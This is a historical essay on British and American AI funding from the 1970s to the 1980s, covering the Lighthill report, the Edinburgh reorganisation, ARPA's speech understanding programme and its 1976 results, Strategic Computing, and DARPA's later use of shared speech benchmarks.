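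The politics of British science made a large request harder to grant. In November 1971 Lord Rothschild, who ran the government's policy unit, proposed that ministries should act as customers and buy applied research from scientists as contractors. His plan mostly affected other research councils, but it put every council under pressure to show that its spending was useful. Lighthill mentioned this pressure in his survey, writing that the public regarded scientists' ability to decide research policy together as "on trial".

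### The commission

Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, requested the Lighthill report in a letter of 20 September 1971, though popular accounts sometimes wrongly say that Parliament commissioned it. The catalogue of Lighthill's papers, Centre for Scientific Archives' *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, quotes the letter, in which Flowers asked for an appreciation of AI, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs", to help the Council form a policy.

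Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluids. He had also run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory. He already had experience of judging an expensive field from outside. In 1966 the UK Atomic Energy Authority put him on a panel to review its plasma physics and nuclear fusion research at the Culham Laboratory, as Archives Hub's *James Lighthill* records. He and Frank Jones, an electronics executive, wrote a minority report. Culham continued its fusion work afterwards, and in 1983 Europe's largest fusion experiment, the Joint European Torus, started up there. It is unclear whether the minority report affected the laboratory's budget. A sponsor can ignore a minority report more easily than a single reviewer's verdict, because it can follow the majority's advice instead.

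Lighthill prepared his AI survey by reading, writing to researchers and visiting Edinburgh. Agar found his estimate of expenses, which was £491.40 for 39 days at £12.60 a day. ALPAC, by comparison, had cost $59,000 and had paid for experiments. Lighthill dated his text July 1972. Flowers planned to chair a group of Lighthill and five other scientists, none of them from Edinburgh. Michie obtained a leaked copy of part of Flowers's submission to the Council, and by August he had written a rebuttal.

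The SRC published the survey early in 1973 as part of a "paper symposium", with replies from four scientists. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the symposium. Lighthill's specific comments on British research, which were the passages most relevant to particular grants, were removed before publication and stayed private. The public version is therefore a general argument about AI, with no budget or list of projects to cut.

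### Automation, the brain and the bridge between them

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that take over particular human tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, built to help biologists and psychologists. Category B lay between them and covered robots, as well as programs that could see, converse or solve problems in miniature worlds such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. The letter B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He thought automation and brain research had so little in common that AI could be a single subject only if category B succeeded in connecting them.

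He found disappointment in all three categories, though much less in A and C. Automation had to compete with ordinary engineering, which set a high standard. One British firm had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system that landed aircraft better than pilots did. The regulator had required a failure rate below one in ten million before certifying it. Lighthill thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. His verdict on machine translation relied on ALPAC, the American review of 1966. He praised DENDRAL, an American program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, because its designers had given it detailed knowledge of chemistry. In category C, he credited computer models with helping psychologists rule out theories that could not work.

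Lighthill judged category B far more harshly. Robots needed a great deal of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club players. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed when applied to real problems.

Lighthill admired one recent piece of work, Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at MIT, and added a postscript about it. Winograd's program could hold a typed conversation about moving blocks on an imaginary table. Some researchers had told Lighthill that it restored their faith in AI as a unified field. He answered that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had barely managed a slow conversation about a table top, and that the method would fail on a wider subject. He expected that over the next 25 years automation would merge with engineering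 and brain models with biology, while category B would lose prestige and then money.

Part of this verdict followed from how Lighthill drew his categories. A robot with a practical use belonged in A, and one that explained something about the brain belonged in C. Category B contained whatever was left, and he judged it by how much it had contributed to A and C. ALPAC had similarly defined machine translation so that any system needing a human editor counted as a failure. However, Michie was badly placed to complain about Lighthill's scheme. Agar points out that in a survey of computing for the SRC, published in 1965, Michie had drawn the field as two large areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on it.

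### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause for the disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a robot has five possible moves at each step and must find a sequence of moves that builds a tower. The possible sequences form a tree, with five branches from the starting point, five more from the end of each of those, and so on. There are 5 sequences of one move, 25 of two moves and 125 of three. With n choices at each of r steps, the number is nʳ. For a computer that checks 1,000 sequences a second:

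- Ten moves give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, which take about 2.7 hours.
- Twenty moves give 5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion sequences, which take about 3,000 years.

Faster hardware helps surprisingly little. In the same 2.7 hours, a computer a thousand times faster could search all sequences of fourteen moves instead of ten.

A rule of thumb for choosing promising moves, which AI researchers call a heuristic, helps much more. If the rule leaves only two moves worth trying at each step, a twenty-move plan has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the slow computer can check them all in under 18 minutes. But if the rule discards a move the robot needs, the search never finds the plan.

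Lighthill worried most about programs that have to combine many pieces of knowledge. A program with 100 facts can group them in threes in 161,700 ways, and one with 1,000 facts can do so in more than 166 million. A program that worked on a table top might therefore fail in an office, even if its method were sound.

Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but noted that people supplied them. He argued that in a chess program, the intelligence lay in the human formula for scoring a position, and the machine contributed only speed and reliability. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who had given AI its name, corrected him on this example in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Experiments had shown, McCarthy wrote, that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more than scoring the resulting positions. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion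 from the beginning, although some had briefly been too hopeful about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex and the main defender of category B in the symposium, thought this was Lighthill's only serious argument against it. He agreed that nobody had found a way for a program to develop its own heuristics for a new subject, but he thought that finding one was a reasonable research aim and that nobody could yet know how much heuristics could achieve. The arithmetic supports Sutherland. It shows that blind search fails on large problems, which both men accepted, but not that people must always supply the heuristics. Lighthill had no proof about what programs could learn that was comparable to Minsky and Papert's proof that a simple perceptron could not compute "exclusive or".

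### A survey without a test

Lighthill listed about fifty people whose work or comments he had drawn on but, as McCarthy complained, did not cite specific papers. He ran no experiment and did not compare programs on a common task. Carroll's ratings of translations for ALPAC had flaws, but another laboratory could repeat them with better materials, which was not possible with Lighthill's two months of reading and correspondence.

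Lighthill wrote that reports from robot laboratories around the world were "all disenchanting". Sutherland replied that a visit to MIT would soon dispel that impression. Because Lighthill did not identify who had reported what, Council members had no way to decide between them.

Michie complained that Lighthill had put five leading Americans, including McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, on his list only because he had read their work, and had not asked for their opinions. He also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the robot research when he visited Edinburgh. By 1973 Edinburgh had a robot called Freddy II that could find the parts of a toy in a heap and assemble them, but Lighthill had finished writing the previous summer.

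Lighthill also used researchers' forecasts against them. Scientists he respected had written to him that machines might have human-level general intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. Sutherland thought wild forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He was right about existing programs, but a funder also has to decide how far to trust applicants' promises, and their past forecasts are fair evidence for that. Sutherland also pointed out that Lighthill's suggestion that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children was not evidence of anything.

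In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990), a former civil servant, went through Lighthill's particular judgements one by one and judged more of them right than wrong. Lam could find no system for recognising continuous speech on the market, and machines still could not read most handwriting. But machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected, with the European Commission using SYSTRAN for official documents, and Lighthill had not foreseen that computer scientists would take up neural networks as a practical tool. Lam acknowledged that if the report discouraged research, it may have helped to make its own forecasts come true.

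### The replies

Sutherland's main objection was that category B had its own aim. He renamed it "basic" research, the study of what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not animals use them or industry has a use for them. Robots were useful for this because they exposed problems that people overlooked when they prepared a program's input by hand. Researchers had not realised how messy real images were, for instance, until they connected cameras to computers. McCarthy, at Stanford, made the same case, arguing that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study the problem separately from either. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test aerodynamic theory, not to link aircraft design with the flight of birds.

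This is a good answer to Lighthill's classification, but it did not give the SRC a strong reason to fund its existing groups. Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million straight away, because Britain had too few first-class people to use it. He wanted to send young researchers to America, bring some Americans over, buy a PDP-10 and support any outstanding individual generously for five to seven years. Michie rejected Sutherland's low opinion of British AI, but said that as founder of the longest-established group he was not the person to rebut it. Instead, he cited a favourable assessment by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute.

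Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory broadly agreed with Lighthill. He said AI's defenders claimed credit for programming ideas that in his experience had come from elsewhere. Some had come from machine translation, which he considered a technological failure but not an intellectual one. He called AI "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. But he thought it would be disastrous for the Council either to refuse to support AI or to give it privileged access to money, because the term was too vague to have a policy about.

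Longuet-Higgins also sided mostly with Lighthill, against his own colleague Michie. He saw no good case for robots as technology and valued AI for what it could reveal about human thought, a study he proposed to call "cognitive science". His reply is less one-sided than the Royal Society suggests when it describes him as firmly on Lighthill's side. He wrote that he had some sympathy with Sutherland's defence of basic research, and he thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software.

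The argument became public in June 1973, when the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three opponents, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. McCarthy argued that slow progress was no reason to abandon a science, because physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. McCarthy later recalled that Lighthill, an expert on fluids, stunned him by replying that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC left the exchange out of the programme.

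American researchers also protested directly to the SRC. Agar lists a letter to Flowers in May 1973 from Nilsson and ten others at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. But they had no say over the Council's budget. McCarthy conceded in his review that AI had been "only moderately successful". He criticised colleagues for writing papers that announced what a program had done without explaining how it worked.

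### Had the Council already decided?

Agar found that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which makes it hard to call the report independent. Howe, who had taken over Gregory's group at Edinburgh, says the Council commissioned the report in reaction to the quarrels there. His account adds to the doubt because it suggests that the Council wanted help with a troublesome grant-holder as well as advice about AI.

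Lighthill later took credit for solving that problem. In November 1982 he wrote to John Kingman, who then chaired the Council, that the atmosphere after his report had allowed Edinburgh to reorganise its AI work satisfactorily while Michie "moved to the sidelines". It is striking that an outside assessor counted this among his successes, but the letter is weaker evidence of what Flowers had wanted eleven years earlier, because by 1982 Lighthill was defending his record.

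Other evidence suggests that the Council had not settled its policy. A panel of computing specialists, whose report the SRC published in 1972, recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. The Council then had expert advice to spend more and advice from Lighthill, an outsider, to be sceptical. It printed Lighthill's survey beside two replies that strongly defended basic AI. Flowers's letter also asked about AI's needs, which he would have had little reason to do if he had already decided to cut its funding.

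The choice of Lighthill may have mattered more than any instructions he was given. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems. A reviewer with that conviction would probably have been hard on category B without being told to. The conviction may even have misled him about Michie, who liked projects with industrial uses and in 1969 had started a company with Howe to sell the group's programming language, POP-2.

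Flowers probably wanted grounds for resisting an expensive expansion and received a broader condemnation than he needed. The stronger claim, that he commissioned the report to justify cutting Edinburgh's funding, would need evidence that someone at the SRC had decided on the cut before September 1971.

### What happened to the money and the people

Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, as quoted in a Taylor & Francis chapter, says that Lighthill called for a virtual halt to all AI research in Britain and that leading groups were nearly dismantled. The first claim is wrong, at least for the published text, in which Lighthill expected substantial progress in automation and brain modelling. The second is closer to the truth. The Royal Society says that funding for basic AI dried up quickly. Chilton Computing and Howe both describe a "massive loss of confidence" lasting about a decade, but their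 wording is too similar to treat them as independent sources. None of the three gives totals for SRC grants before and after 1973, so the size of the cut is uncertain.

*A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, by Williams, Galanos and Yang, reports that Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff by 1979. That was very few for what had been one of a handful of AI centres in the world, but the figure exaggerates the loss, because Michie's group was by then a separate unit and two prominent theorists, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, had moved to the university's computer science department in 1979.

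The University of Edinburgh made some of the changes itself. After the report, it appointed a committee under Norman Feather to examine its AI research, because the earlier reorganisation had not reduced the tension among senior staff. In 1974 the committee recommended keeping AI research but replacing the separate units with a single department. Michie got his own Machine Intelligence Research Unit outside the department, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The new department also addressed a complaint from the rest of the university by teaching undergraduates, which its predecessors had not done. These changes might well have happened without Lighthill's report, since the quarrels predated it.

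| Year | Change at Edinburgh |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Gregory leaves for Bristol |
| 1973 | The SRC publishes Lighthill's survey |
| 1974 | Single AI department and separate unit for Michie; Longuet-Higgins leaves for Sussex |
| 1976 | Work on the Freddy II robot ends |
| 1979 | Burstall and Plotkin move to computer science; four academic staff remain in AI |
| 1983 | The Alvey programme begins, and staff numbers later reach 15 |

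Research continued while funding was scarce. The Freddy II work went on for three years after the report. Alan Bundy's group wrote a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English, and Geoffrey Hinton completed a doctoral thesis on computer vision in 1977. David Warren and his colleagues produced a fast version of the programming language Prolog for the DECsystem-10, as the PDP-10 had been renamed, so the Edinburgh researchers evidently got access to the kind of machine they had asked for. Much of this was general research on reasoning and language, which Lighthill had discouraged.

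Lam offers a convincing explanation of how the Lighthill report could reduce funding without listing any cuts. He had sat on a government research board and a jury in the same period and found that they behaved alike. Members who did not know what to think kept quiet until somebody expressed a strong view, then agreed with it. Lighthill's report supplied the strong view on AI. Lam thought its effect was far greater than a literal reading would justify, especially on the great majority who had never read it. They knew only that it was unfavourable, so they could easily miss its distinction between good automation and bad robots. If Lam is right, the report mattered most in the many small decisions where a committee might otherwise have gone either way.

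### Japan and the Alvey programme

Britain reversed its policy within a few months in 1982. Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers for AI, and British officials feared being left behind. In September the SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting to review research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the words "artificial intelligence". The council accepted the meeting's findings.

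In October Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer delivered the review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh. Needham had supported Lighthill in the symposium, and Lighthill had acknowledged Swinnerton-Dyer's help. Their recommendation shows that an assessor's view may not be permanent, though they were advising a Council that had already begun to change course.

The knowledge-based systems work became part of the Alvey programme, which the government started in 1983 to fund joint advanced computing projects between companies and universities. The programme was worth about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid about £200 million. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. The programme also gave the university major funding over five years to demonstrate continuous speech recognition. Lighthill had thought earlier spending on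 that subject was wholly wasted.

Lam attributes AI's return mainly to competition from Japan. Howe gives more weight to expert systems, whose practical success had shown companies that AI could be useful. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign rival is more alarming when its technology seems to work. Neither explanation depends on anyone having refuted Lighthill. The successful systems were narrow and relied on specialist knowledge, much as he had recommended, and general-purpose intelligence still seemed remote. Warren's Prolog, written at Edinburgh while funding was scarce, strongly influenced the design of the Japanese project that brought the money back.

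## American defence funding for speech and AI, 1969–1993

John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, criticised speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". No agency had asked for his opinion, and he reported no experiment.

Pierce thought the field attracted money because it was glamorous. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Liberman's obituary of a leading speech researcher at IBM, quotes Pierce comparing the field's appeal to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". Pierce wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them.

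Pierce also had a scientific argument, which *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises. People hear only part of what someone says and fill in the rest from memory and expectation. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot. Pierce inferred that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

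Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, so he could act on his own opinion. According to Furui, Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it only some years later, when the researcher Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman thinks Pierce's letter was even more devastating than the ALPAC report. He says most American companies and academics spent the next decade on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from one speaker, or stayed out of the field.

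Pierce's opinion halted speech research at the laboratory where he had authority, but it did not end government funding. ARPA disagreed with him and started a five-year speech programme two years after his letter.

### ARPA's laboratories and the Mansfield Amendment

ARPA could disregard Pierce because a few of its officials decided which computing research to support. Its Information Processing Techniques Office, which opened in 1962, turned American AI from small projects into a large field. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) identifies four favoured centres: MIT, Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon), Stanford University and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

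The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, had taught at MIT and later returned there to run Project MAC before going back to ARPA for a second term. He justified AI to the Pentagon as a key to better command-and-control systems. ARPA officials asked how the armed services could use the research they funded, but they could interpret the question generously. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the office often assumed in the 1960s that whatever was good for the nation would be good for the agency.

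This arrangement became harder to defend in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over the office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. A separate line was easier to question than a one-third share of another project, and Roberts had to justify it to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress. The National Research Council found that the change hardly reduced funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. But the laboratories had to write more interim reports and produce more tangible results.

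The Mansfield Amendment, part of the defence authorisation act of 19 November 1969 (Public Law 91-121), restricted the Defense Department to basic research with "direct and apparent" utility to specific military functions. It applied to the whole department and caused several basic computing programmes to move to the National Science Foundation. Its supporters were reacting to the Vietnam War and the military's influence on universities, not to any finding about AI.

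Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Congress prohibited ARPA from funding research unrelated to military needs in 1973, but he does not name the act. The 1969 date is better documented, and it is unclear what, if anything, Congress added in 1973. The date matters for judging Lighthill's influence in America, because the main legal pressure on ARPA to fund practical work began more than three years before the Science Research Council published his report.

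### The speech programme's targets

Speech was easier than most AI to justify under the new rules because it would let military users give a computer orders while their hands were busy, and because people speak much faster than they type. Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under Pierce, a prominent official adviser. Roberts recalled Pierce saying that no one could make a computer understand human speech. The committee may have been ALPAC, whose subject was translation.

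Roberts wanted a system that could handle a 10,000-word vocabulary from any speaker. ARPA asked a group of specialists whether they could build such a system in three years, one that worked in real time and with background noise. After a couple of days they said no, but they thought they had a good chance in five years if ARPA accepted easier goals. Bill Woods of Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts, described this consultation in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975).

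The group included Licklider and Allen Newell, a founder of AI at Carnegie Mellon. The IBM researcher Jelinek names both as the main forces behind the programme in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009). So experts with a stake in the field set the standard for judging it, and they cut the vocabulary to a tenth of what the sponsor had asked for. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund a second five-year project afterwards.

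Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, list the targets. By 1976 a system should:

- accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room and with a good microphone
- need only slight tuning for each speaker
- handle 1,000 words, with a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task
- misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences
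- run in a few times real time on a computer that carried out 100 million instructions a second.

The limit of "a few times real time" gave the computer about three seconds to process each second of speech, enough for roughly 300 million instructions. The error target measured meaning, so a system could get a word wrong and still pass if it produced the correct database query. Hearsay-II, one of two systems from Carnegie Mellon, eventually got the meaning wrong in 9 per cent of its test sentences and at least one word wrong in 19 per cent.

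The narrow task was a way around Pierce's scientific objection. He was right that the sound alone was not enough to recognise speech, but a small vocabulary and a known subject could supply much of the missing information. Early in the programme, researchers asked people to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. The readers made errors on about 25 per cent of the sounds, even when they could name several possibilities. A computer then listed vocabulary words that fitted their partial descriptions, and the readers chose combinations that made sense. With this help they identified 96 per cent of the words.

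### How the systems scored

Carnegie Mellon's other system, Harpy, took the idea of a restricted language furthest. Its designers wrote down every sentence pattern the grammar allowed and replaced each word with a small map of its possible pronunciations. A computer took 13 hours to join these maps into one network of 15,000 points, and every route through it was a permitted sentence.

Harpy divided speech into short segments and compared them with the network from left to right. At each step it kept the routes whose scores were close to the best so far and discarded the rest. It typically examined only about 3 per cent of the network. This avoided the worst of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described, but Harpy had no correct route for a sentence outside the grammar. Its networks also grew very large as the language became more complex.

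Hearsay-II had a more flexible design, in which separate programs for syllables, words and grammar posted guesses on a shared "blackboard" and could build on one another's guesses. BBN's HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") had a broadly similar design, with more fixed connections between its parts. The System Development Corporation (SDC), which had been working with SRI, also entered a system. SRI's system never got a real acoustic front end, so it has no comparable score.

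The results from September 1976 were:

| System | Test | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Many speakers | Not specified | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 196 | 56% | 500 |
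| SDC | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 105 | 76% | 92 |

The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows at each point in a sentence, so a higher number means the system has more possibilities to rule out. The targets required an artificial grammar but did not specify how restrictive it could be, which made the test much easier for some teams than for others. HWIM's branching factor was nearly six times Harpy's, and unlike the two Carnegie Mellon systems, HWIM had no practice sentences from each speaker. Its poor score is therefore weak evidence that BBN's method was worse. Erman and colleagues warn that comparisons between the laboratories are extremely difficult, although Harpy and Hearsay-II used the same task and test data.

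Hearsay-II was also tested on only 22 sentences. It misunderstood two of them, or 9 per cent, and a third mistake would have put it over the limit. A system that misunderstands one sentence in five on average would make two mistakes or fewer on a test of that size about 15 per cent of the time. Harpy's result is much more reliable. The system made about nine mistakes in 184 sentences, when the target allowed 18, and used less than a tenth of the permitted computation.

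### Why no follow-on came

Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, concluded that only Harpy had clearly met and exceeded the specifications. The National Research Council says only that Harpy came closest to meeting them and may have exceeded them. Some researchers and officials, including research managers at DARPA (as ARPA had become), thought the programme had failed. People disagreed partly because nobody had settled the full details of the tests when the programme began. DARPA let it end without the second five years that Roberts had planned.

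But funding was in doubt before anyone had seen the final scores. In November 1975, ten months before the tests, Major Carlstrom of DARPA told a workshop of researchers and government users that speech recognition had advanced enough for realistic demonstrations, but that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He said the programme would end in a year and the agency would probably find it hard to keep paying at the same level. Carlstrom did not rule out further support, and he was looking for other agencies that might contribute. Still, his remarks make it unlikely that the scores were the main reason for the decision.

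The agency's leadership had also changed. According to DARPA's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 60 Years*, George Heilmeier in 1975 replaced Stephen Lukasik, who was director when the programme started. Roberts had planned a follow-on, but this did not commit his successors to one.

Licklider later said that the project met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it". In his view it had not produced a conspicuously good device to demonstrate, and many people felt that speech understanding was ahead of its time. This plausibly explains how a system could meet its targets and its programme still end. Harpy could answer requests about a collection of documents if the user kept to an artificial grammar, but that was far from anything a military user would want to buy. The targets measured whether research had progressed as planned, while a sponsor deciding whether to fund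 five more years also wanted to know whether the result would be useful.

This makes the programme an incomplete go/no-go test. It had a deadline and numerical goals, but nobody had agreed exactly how to measure success or promised more money for achieving it. Mark Stefik instead concluded in 1985 that imposing short-term goals on an immature field was dangerous. The 1976 results only partly support him, since the short-term goals had produced Harpy, and the dispute was over how to interpret its score.

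DARPA did not end its speech programme in 1974, although it may have threatened or reduced an individual contract that year. The programme was still running in November 1975, and Carnegie Mellon's researchers tested their systems in September 1976. Popular histories say that DARPA felt cheated by Carnegie Mellon and cancelled a $3 million contract in 1974, but $3 million a year was the budget for the whole programme, which several organisations shared.

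Private money kept part of the work going. IBM had started a speech group under Fred Jelinek in 1972 and continued it after DARPA's programme ended in 1976. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method at Carnegie Mellon with the programme's support, joined IBM in 1975. Their program at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Its first general-purpose dictation program, introduced in 1990, required users to pause between words. A program for continuous speech, which DARPA's programme had aimed at, followed in 1997, 21 years after that programme ended.

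### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

American robotics research also lost funding in these years, as speech research did. After Lighthill's 1973 report, the Defense Department set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. Its members included some of the field's leading researchers. According to the National ResearchCouncil, they raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and their work informed Heilmeier, then a senior official in defence research. DARPA moved money from robotics to projects with a definite military purpose, which hurt SRI in particular.

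This is the best evidence that the Lighthill report affected American funding, but it is not conclusive. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later worked at DARPA, said the report "didn't affect this country". The Mansfield Amendment and Roberts's separate budget line were already pushing the agency in the same direction. Lighthill and the American panel may have made robotics an easier target without prompting the agency to look for one.

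Haigh's argument that there was no first AI winter rests mainly on the field's growth. In 1973 the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, so AI was growing faster than other parts of computing. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

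These membership figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of interest, but they are weaker evidence about funding. Joining a society costs little, and many members worked in other fields and thought only that AI might be relevant to them. Membership could have tripled while a robotics laboratory was laying people off. Haigh grants that people at the most prominent sites may have been suffering, but points out that they were also the most likely to write memoirs and shape how the field remembered the decade.

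The cuts did not affect all the prominent sites equally. SRI lost robotics funding, and the teams in the speech programme lost $3 million a year between them. The Council's account of MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon describes closer supervision more than large cuts to their grants. "Winter" reasonably describes what happened to robotics at SRI and to large speech projects, but it is misleading for American AI as a whole.

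### Strategic Computing

DARPA's spending on AI rose sharply after 1983, when it announced the Strategic Computing programme in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The agency committed $1 billion over a planned ten years. It organised the research around three applications: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60 per cent of the money was for industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors doing software or AI research were established defence companies.

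The design met the demand for military relevance and gave the armed services a reason to support AI. It also made progress easy for outsiders to judge. They would see a vehicle that could not stay on a road as a failure, even if its designers had learned a good deal about computer vision. The contractors had trouble meeting the most visible milestones, sometimes because the AI did not work well enough and sometimes because they could not integrate it into a larger system.

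The mathematician Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. He dismissed expert systems as clever programming. He wanted the agency to concentrate on technologies that were about to take off, and he did not think AI was one of them. People in the field remembered his cuts as deep and brutal. He made them on his own authority, without a public assessment like ALPAC's or Lighthill's that researchers could read and answer.

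The National Research Council's budget figures show a smaller and more uneven change than those memories suggest. The table gives federal spending on AI research in millions of dollars. The Strategic Computing column is the difference between the Council's totals with and without that programme.

| Year | All federal AI research | Strategic Computing | DARPA's basic AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
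| 1984 | 105.6 | 49 | 21.6 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 63 | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 252 | 116 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 92 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 115 | 36 |

Strategic Computing's spending on AI fell by about a fifth in 1987 and recovered almost completely the next year. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by $8 million, or 18 per cent, in 1988. This was a real loss for the university groups that depended on the money, but civilian agencies increased their own spending on basic research by $8.5 million, and total federal spending still rose.

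The researchers' complaints may have been justified, because the figures stop in 1988 and budgets often fall a year or more after the decision to cut them. Total funding can also stay level when individual projects end, if new contracts replace them. After 1988, DARPA shifted its emphasis in advanced computing towards problems such as weather modelling. Its information sciences budget, which included some basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

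Meanwhile, the commercial market for specialised AI computers had collapsed. Many AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, and several companies sold expensive machines designed to run it. Strategic Computing had helped attract investors to these companies. In the late 1980s, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others became good enough for the same work and cost much less, so customers stopped buying Lisp machines.

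Expert systems were useful for narrow tasks, but a small change in a company's products or procedures could make one obsolete. Customers learned this from using them, not from a government committee. Their disappointment and DARPA's doubts reinforced each other, because the agency had hoped that a commercial AI industry would grow up around its programme.

The federal government spent more than two and a half times as much on AI in 1988 as in 1984, although corporations withdrew and companies failed. Haigh therefore went too far when he said in a later talk that everything in Drew McDermott's worst case of 1984 had happened by 1989. That worst case included nobody being able to get money for anything connected with AI.

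Some of the research also proved useful later. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US military used an AI planning system called DART to help deploy troops and supplies. According to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a former ARPA director believed DART had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. Both the association and the former director had reasons to defend that spending, so their account is not independent. But it illustrates the risk of judging a ten-year programme after four years by its most visible failures.

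### Shared data and a fixed score

Speech research was already recovering when Schwartz arrived. DARPA had begun to fund it on a large scale again in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. The dispute over Harpy had made DARPA's managers and the researchers careful, and this time they agreed on test methods and criteria in advance.

Charles Wayne took this further when he started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986. Every group worked on the same task and developed its system with the same recordings, and a computer program scored the results by a rule everyone knew beforehand. The National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology) helped run the tests each year. It was the government's measurement laboratory and had no system of its own to promote.

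Jelinek's group at IBM had been working this way since the 1970s, comparing methods on fixed sets of data and keeping whichever did best. Liberman regards this as an answer to Pierce, because it turned each new system into a proper experiment. If two programs differ in one component and one makes fewer errors on the same recordings, researchers have learned something about that component.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

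word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong word, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. Suppose someone says "show the ships in port" and the system prints "show ships in the port". It has left out one word and added one, so the rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent. A weakness of the score is that it treats every word as equally important, so missing "the" counts as much as missing "not".

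An early shared task, Resource Management, used questions about naval vessels. The samples Jelinek reproduces include "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The subject was still restricted, as in the tasks of 1976, but all the groups now faced the same restriction, so a low score could no longer result from choosing a harder grammar than everyone else.

Many researchers disliked the system at first and complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten, but they gradually saw its advantages. New groups could join without first collecting expensive recordings, and universities and companies from outside the programme, including AT&T and the University of Cambridge, took part. Good ideas spread quickly because everyone could see which method had won.

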